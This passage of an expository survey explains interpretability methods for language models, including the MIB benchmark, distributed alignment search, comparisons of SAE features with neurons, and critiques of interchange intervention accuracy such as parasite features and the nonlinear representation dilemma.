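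Methods that patch with counterfactual values also score higher on MIB than those that patch with average values. This is consistent with the argument for using counterfactuals, but the advantage comes partly from the test itself, because its final evaluation also patches with counterfactual values.

The true edges of the InterpBench model are known, so researchers can test methods without relying on faithfulness, by scoring how well each one ranks true edges above false ones. A perfect score is 1, and guessing should average 0.5. Of the five attribution methods that Arad and colleagues list, integrated gradients over activations scored highest, at 0.81, and integrated gradients over inputs scored lowest, at 0.71. This is only one artificial model, but the result is a reason not to assume that the most faithful circuit is also the correct one.

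A correct circuit lists components and connections but doesn't explain what the components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that MIB and similar benchmarks test only how well methods locate circuits, and proposes a benchmark, built on InterpBench, for explanations of the components' functions.

### Featurizers and distributed alignment search

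In the variable track, a method receives a hypothesis in the form of a causal model and has to find the part of a hidden vector that holds one of the causal model's variables. A variable may not line up with individual entries of the vector, so researchers use a featurizer, a function that rewrites the vector in other coordinates where the variable may be easier to isolate. They choose some of the new coordinates, replace their values with those from the counterfactual run, and convert the result back. The track scores methods by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

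Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger developed with Wu, Potts, Icard and Goodman, learns the coordinates. With $h_o$ and $h_c$ again the vectors from the original and counterfactual runs, and $R$ a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, the patched vector is

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

$R^\top h_o$ gives the original's position along these directions, and $R^\top h_c$ gives the counterfactual's. The patch adds the difference along these directions and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Training keeps the language model's weights fixed and adjusts only $R$, by gradient descent, until the patched model gives the outputs that the causal model predicts.

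With $W = RR^\top$, this becomes the patching formula from the belief study. Desiderata-based masking selects its directions from a fixed list, while DAS can rotate its directions freely. In MIB, the list can be the hidden vector's own entries (which MIB calls neurons, even in the residual stream), its principal components (perpendicular directions along which the data vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

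### Two variables in a multiple-choice question

MCQA shows why the choice of counterfactual matters. Suppose the box is brown and the options are A gray, B black, C white and D brown. The causal model first computes the position of the correct option, fourth, and then looks up the letter there, "D". Position and letter are separate variables, but no experiment can tell them apart if the options in every question are labeled A to D in order.

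In a counterfactual question, brown is the second option and the labels are K, R, T and M, so the answer is "R". If the patched features hold the position, the original run should output "B", the letter of its own second option. If they hold the letter, it should output "R", which isn't one of the original question's labels. The "beer" experiment on beliefs uses the same logic.

Arad and colleagues list these interchange intervention accuracies, in per cent, for several variables. Each main figure is an average over layers and sets of counterfactuals, and the figure in parentheses is for the best layer.

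| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Answer letter, Gemma-2 | City's continent, Gemma-2 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 75 (85) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Masked neurons | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 66 (71) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Masked principal components | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 63 (70) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Masked SAE features | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 64 (72) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
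| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 48 (62) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

The best-layer score and the average across layers measure different things. For the answer letter, replacing the whole vector at the best layer works every time, because late in the model the vector already contains the answer. A good featurizer isn't needed there, and only the average shows that DAS can also pick out the letter at other layers. Answer position is a harder test, because replacing the whole vector reaches only 77% even at the best layer, and DAS adds 16 points.

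In RAVEL the variables are a city's country, continent and language. Replacing the features for Paris's continent with those from a run on Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Asia but still give its language as French. DAS led here too, but it scored lower on country (57% on average in Gemma-2) and language (62%) than on continent.

The methods' main failure was in locating the carry variable. In Gemma-2, no method averaged more than 33% or exceeded 44% at its best layer. DAS did better in Llama-3.1, but its 65% at the best layer is far below the score expected if the model added numbers by carrying the one. A low score can mean that the search failed or that the model has no such variable, and IIA alone doesn't distinguish the two.

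### Are SAE features worse than neurons?

MIB's most contentious result is Mueller and colleagues' conclusion that SAE features were no better than neurons for locating variables. Many researchers use SAEs because their features are often easier to interpret than neurons. Mueller, Belinkov and Bau weren't opponents of SAEs, having also co-written *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which builds circuits out of SAE features.

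The comparison with DAS reveals little about SAEs because the two methods are trained with different information. DAS is trained to find a specific variable, using pairs of inputs and the outputs that the causal model predicts. Mueller and colleagues call it a skyline, a reference for how well a method can do with that supervision. An SAE learns its features without labels, before anyone has named a variable.

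Comparing SAE features with neurons is much fairer, because both methods use the same supervised mask and differ only in whether it selects from SAE features or neurons. In the MCQA, RAVEL and carry results, neurons have the higher average in all 12 comparisons. At the best layer, SAE features lead in three of the 12, by one point each. One of these is the continent variable in Gemma-2, the only exception that Mueller and colleagues name on the project's website.

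The gap is 6 to 12 points on MCQA, which has 110 training examples, but only 1 to 4 points on RAVEL, which has 100,000. A mask over a long list of SAE features might need more data, though the gap is also 9 points for the carry variable in Llama-3.1, which has tens of thousands of examples. Another possible cause is that an SAE only approximates the vector it rewrites, so swapping its features may leave some of the information behind. This would explain why masked SAE features did worse at their best layer than the whole vector for answer position in Gemma-2.

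Still, MIB tests only variables that someone has already thought of, and the main reason to train an SAE is to find features that nobody has thought of. An SAE could be poor at isolating answer position and still be the best way to discover an unexpected concept. MIB's result is therefore good evidence against using SAE features to test an existing hypothesis, but much weaker evidence against SAEs in general.

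AxBench (2025), a benchmark for steering models that Geiger and Potts co-wrote, also found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenged the usual reason for building circuits from SAE features, which is that circuits need far fewer features than neurons. They studied how Llama-3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Earlier comparisons had used each MLP's output, which mixes its neurons together. Using the neurons' activations before they are mixed made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method as well, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, as few as with SAE features.

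Subject-verb agreement is a simple task with templated sentences, so this may not hold for more complicated behaviour. The three results are also not fully independent, since Arora and Wu also co-wrote AxBench with Geiger.

Their attribution method, RelP, replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when it computes gradients, and needs a single backward pass. Arora and colleagues describe it as the best attribution method on MIB. It has the best or equal-best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks, but its average of 0.08 is the same as plain attribution patching's.

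### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran an open competition on MIB in 2025. Four teams entered ten methods. The organisers included Mueller, Belinkov and Dana Arad, who all co-wrote MIB.

To locate circuits, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the edge scores from three forms of attribution patching with those from edge pruning, a slower method that learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. They started the pruning from attribution scores instead of from scratch. Across three combinations of model and task, the average CPR was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for integrated gradients, and CMD was 0.03 for both. Averaging the three attribution methods without pruning brought no overall gain, because results improved on IOI but the MCQA score fell from 1.15 to 0.79.

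In their *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose a circuit's edges once they have been scored. Some scores were unstable. In GPT-2 on IOI, the scores of 9.1% of edges switched between positive and negative across ten samples of the data, so the same edge seemed to help in one sample and hurt in another. Filtering out such edges and replacing the usual greedy selection with an exact optimiser raised CPR on four of six combinations of model and task and lowered it on two. The largest gain was on IOI in Qwen-2.5, from 2.27 to 2.51.

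The optimiser was much better than greedy selection at maximising the total score of the selected edges, but its circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate edge scores. The result would also be expected if the effects of edges aren't additive, in which case more accurate scores for single edges wouldn't be enough.

A third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. This worked well on IOI in GPT-2, with a CPR of 2.24, but not on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where the CPR was 0.35. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, since the ranking depends on the metric. They also didn't compare how much computation the methods need, which matters for ensembles that run four methods to get one circuit. They kept the leaderboard open for new entries after the competition.

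The gains were larger for variables, although only one team took part. It extended DAS with nonlinear functions in two ways. The simple version passes the features through a squashing function (tanh), and a more flexible version adds a small MLP during training. On RAVEL in Llama-3.1, the simple version raised the average from 75% to 84% for continent, 58% to 70% for country and 63% to 72% for language. The flexible version did about equally well. On answer position in the same model, it scored 81%, compared with 77% for DAS.

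The simple version did not help with the carry variable, where it averaged 53% against 54% for DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough featurizer can find a variable that the model doesn't have, and they ask for further checks before anyone treats the higher scores as evidence of better explanations.

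## Does a successful interchange intervention show that the model uses the variable?

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) means that researchers can control a network as if it contained the variable, but it doesn't prove that the network uses the variable when nobody is intervening. Critics have found several ways that a network can have a high IIA without using the variable. Their objections mainly concern distributed alignment search (DAS), but they could apply to any method that searches for whichever directions give the predicted output.

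### Dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a subspace can change a model's output through a pathway that is normally inactive. For example, suppose a hidden vector has two entries. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the input, but later layers don't use it. The second would affect later layers if it changed, but it is 0 on every input. Neither entry carries information from the input to the output.

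Now patch along the diagonal between them, $r = (1,1)^\top/\sqrt{2}$, from a run with the vector $(1,0)$ into a run with the vector $(-1,0)$. The DAS formula gives

$$h = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix} + r\,r^\top\left[\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The second entry is now 1, a value it never takes in a normal run, and the output changes as if the first entry mattered. Replacing the whole vector would have given $(1,0)$ and left the output unchanged. Makelov and colleagues concluded that subspace patching needs additional evidence, not that it is useless.

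Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024 that using such directions is not in itself a fault. Their argument, as summarised in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), is that a genuine feature may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so finding an ignored component doesn't show that the feature is fake. That seems right, but it doesn't resolve the problem in the two-entry example, where the input has no effect on the output until someone patches. Geiger co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the paper it answers.

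### Any algorithm in any network

DAS only rotates hidden vectors before swapping part of them. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require such a simple map, and some networks do store information in nonlinear ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

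- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different hidden vectors at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden vector that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the fact that a hidden vector unique to one input identifies that input. A flexible enough map can therefore look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input and store it in a separate coordinate. When an experimenter swaps that coordinate, the reverse map converts the result into a hidden vector that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The map in effect carries out the algorithm, so the network only has to produce the answer.

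The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. The most striking ones tested indirect object identification in Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised algorithm's one variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a reversible neural network as the map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100% even in models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

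Linear maps may miss variables that a model uses, but without some restriction on the map, even perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't show that the model uses the variable. However, Sutter and colleagues found that the learned map had low IIA when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training data.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They grant that a network implements an algorithm if any map connects the two, because such a map gives control over the network. But they say that not every true claim of this kind is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also help predict what the system will do on new inputs or after further training.

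Their example is a child who learns the pair-matching task that the small network with hand-set weights solved. If the child checks each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work for pairs of arrows. We couldn't predict this if the child used a lookup table for the original pictures. Geiger and colleagues defend linear maps on similar grounds, arguing that an explanation is more likely to hold on unseen inputs if the algorithm's variables take a form that the network uses.

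They also write that the maps are hard to find and that even multi-layer reversible networks couldn't learn them. In the main experiments, that was true of only one algorithm, whose IIA stayed around 50%, while the maps for the others scored highly. Their argument about generalisation is much stronger, and Sutter and colleagues make a similar one. But neither side offers a rule for which maps to allow.

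### Parasite features

Even with a linear map, an interchange intervention can succeed when the model doesn't use the variable, as Sutter and colleagues show in *Parasite Features*. They start with a thought experiment about a normal English model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, and give it no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Patching along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number can still make it look as if the subject's gender decides between "is" and "are".

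The neuron is a discriminative direction, which separates inputs into two groups. The direction for verb number is a steering direction, which changes the output predictably when someone moves the vector along it. A parasite feature links two such directions that have no causal connection in the model.

A general linear map makes this easier than a rotation does. When DAS patches a single direction, it uses that direction both to read a value from the counterfactual run and to write it into the original. A general linear map can read along one direction, $w$, and write along another, $v$:

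$$h = h_o + v\,w^\top(h_c - h_o), \qquad w^\top v = 1$$

The condition on the right is easy to meet. Let $d$ be the discriminative direction and $s$ the steering direction, perpendicular to each other, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small number. Then $w = d + \varepsilon s$ and $v = s/\varepsilon$ satisfy it, and the patch becomes

$$h = h_o + s\left[\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,d^\top(h_c-h_o) + s^\top(h_c-h_o)\right]$$

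The patch multiplies the difference in gender by $1/\varepsilon$ and adds it along the direction that controls verb number. It also amplifies small differences between sentences of the same gender, so the paper's theorem requires these differences to be small compared with the gap between genders. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions.

Their experiments needed maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotates the vector, then applies an unrestricted linear transformation to two coordinates, one of which the researchers patch. In Pythia-1B, they trained such a map to give masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, although every subject was singular. This map worked better than a pure rotation, and it worked best at layer 4.

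Nobody would seriously propose that rule for English, so the second case, the carry variable in two-digit addition, matters more. The methods in the MIB benchmark had largely failed to find this variable. In Llama-3.1-8B, interventions using the more flexible map changed the tens digit as the carrying hypothesis predicts, with the best results at layer 20.

To see whether these features were genuine, Sutter and colleagues moved prompts to points across the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. In both cases, the original prompts separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. When they trained the same kind of map on genuine number agreement, the prompts already lay in the regions that matched their outputs. They also removed the two carry dimensions from Llama. Its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions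 left it at 99.1%. Other components may have compensated, but the model hardly seems to need these dimensions to add. They could also make the same discriminative direction shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying.

Sutter and colleagues still recommend trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, because models may represent some variables in complicated ways. But they want researchers to check for parasites rather than rely on high intervention accuracy alone. Finding a parasite doesn't prove that the variable is absent, since Llama could still represent the carry in a nonlinear form.

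### What stronger evidence looks like

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) also studies addition in Llama-3.1-8B, and it supports its account with much more than IIA. Sheridan Feucht is at Northeastern and Tal Haklay is at the Technion. Geiger, by then at the company Goodfire, is one of three senior authors. Bau gave feedback on early drafts but is not an author.

They found that Llama answers "What is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Language models represent the months in a circle, so Llama could have moved six steps around it instead.

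The researchers first trained DAS separately on questions about months, weekdays and hours, and on plain addition. For the three calendar and clock tasks, swapping either input (for example, the starting month or the number of months to add) at the last token succeeded more than 95% of the time just before the MLP at layer 18. Just after that MLP, IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, while IIA for the answer reached 100%. This suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs.

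So far this evidence, which uses 8 or 16 learned dimensions, is the kind that the critics question. The next experiment patched between tasks to test predictions that DAS had not been trained to satisfy. For example, patching from "6+8=" into any question about months should give "February". At layer 18, such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three tasks, and for months, they did so about as often as the model normally answers correctly. Patching from a month question into an addition problem gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. Even when the model got the month question wrong, 63% of these patches still gave the correct sum.

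Feucht and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple readouts of a hidden vector, on plain addition. They found that the model represents a sum $n$ as angles $2\pi n/T$ on several circles, with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even. Changing these angles also steered the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the probes had been trained only on addition. However, they had to scale the features up by a factor of 10, and they suspect that the features alone may not fully override later computation. Such a large change is also far from anything the model does normally, so this is the weakest part of their evidence.

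The strongest evidence comes from the neurons. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP, that write strongly into the subspace DAS found for the sum. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons also form groups that match the periods of the circles. DAS helped to select them, but the drop in accuracy from zeroing them doesn't depend on any learned map. The parasitic carry feature failed a similar test in the same model.

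These findings may also explain why the carry variable was so hard to find. A model that represents the whole sum as angles has no obvious need to carry a one, though this is only a conjecture. The study covers a single model and doesn't explain how that model converts a sum of 14 to February.

### Do the objections reach the belief study?

The critics tested other tasks, so one can only infer how far their objections apply to the lookbacks in the belief study. The main results seem to withstand the objections. Replacing the entire vector at the last token gave the predicted answer, "beer", without any learned map that could have done the computation in place of the model. The replacement was also a vector that the model had produced on another story. Such a patch can't join two unrelated directions within the vector, as in the two-entry example, where replacing the whole vector had no effect.

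The masked patches are more vulnerable to this problem than the whole-vector patches because training chose their directions. But the mask could only select from the singular vectors of real samples, and those can't include a direction that is zero in every sample. A masked patch could still be misleading if one singular vector mixed a discriminative direction with a steering direction. The masked and whole-vector patches agree, which makes this less likely to explain the main effects.

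Whole-vector patching has a different weakness. It can't separate variables held in the same vector. The "beer" result doesn't show which part of the vector acts as the pointer, or what else the vector stores. Finding out requires a mask or a learned subspace, and then further tests like those in *Arithmetic in the Wild*.

### Finding where a hypothesis fails

Even a whole-vector patch can support a hypothesis on some inputs but not others, as the work on longer lists showed, and an average IIA doesn't show this difference. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, another paper with Geiger as a senior author, presents a method for finding the inputs on which a hypothesis works. The researchers patch in both directions between pairs of inputs and link two inputs if both patches give the predicted result. They then search for large sets of inputs, or buckets, with at least 98% of the possible links, and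 train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong in each bucket.

For lists of ten groups in Gemma-2-2B, only 24% of the possible links existed under the hypothesis that the model finds an item by its position. The main bucket mostly contained questions about the first three groups and the last one. Selecting new questions by position gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 90%, and selecting them by sparse autoencoder features gave 98%.

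The method also exposed a misleading subspace for the language spoken in a city. In Llama-3.1-8B, the subspace's overall IIA was only 14.3%, but its IIA was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. The subspace distinguished a few large groups and didn't represent language in general. The method helps repair a hypothesis, but its buckets are still based on interchange interventions, so a parasite feature could pass the test within a bucket.

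Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues tested IIA in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026). They built a benchmark of ten systems with known high-level explanations, ranging from a simulated gas to a microprocessor, and added deliberately wrong explanations. They also ran six controlled experiments, each with a subtle fault in the explanation, and IIA detected only two of the faults. IIA compares outputs but not intermediate variables, and it doesn't test whether the parts that an explanation leaves out are irrelevant.

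Their alternative, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{\nu,\mu}\left[D\big(H_{\nu},\ \tau(N_{\mu})\big)\right]$$

Here $H_\nu$ is the state of the causal model after an intervention $\nu$, and $N_\mu$ is the state of the detailed system after a matching intervention $\mu$. The map $\tau$ translates the system's state into the causal model's variables, and $D$ measures the difference. Some interventions also disturb the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, and the error rises if this changes the result. Without these disturbances, CAE missed two of the six faults. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a valid explanation from an invalid one, although detecting errors that affect few inputs takes more.

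CAE doesn't solve the problem of overly flexible maps. It takes the map as given, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a contrived one could still pass. The only transformer in their benchmark is one they compiled from a short program, not a trained language model. CAE would be difficult to apply to the belief study. For continuous variables, it disturbs the omitted parts of the model with random noise. The lookback account omits most of a 70-billion-parameter model, but it isn't meant to imply that those parts are irrelevant to reading a story. A high error could just mean that the noise had stopped the model from understanding the text.
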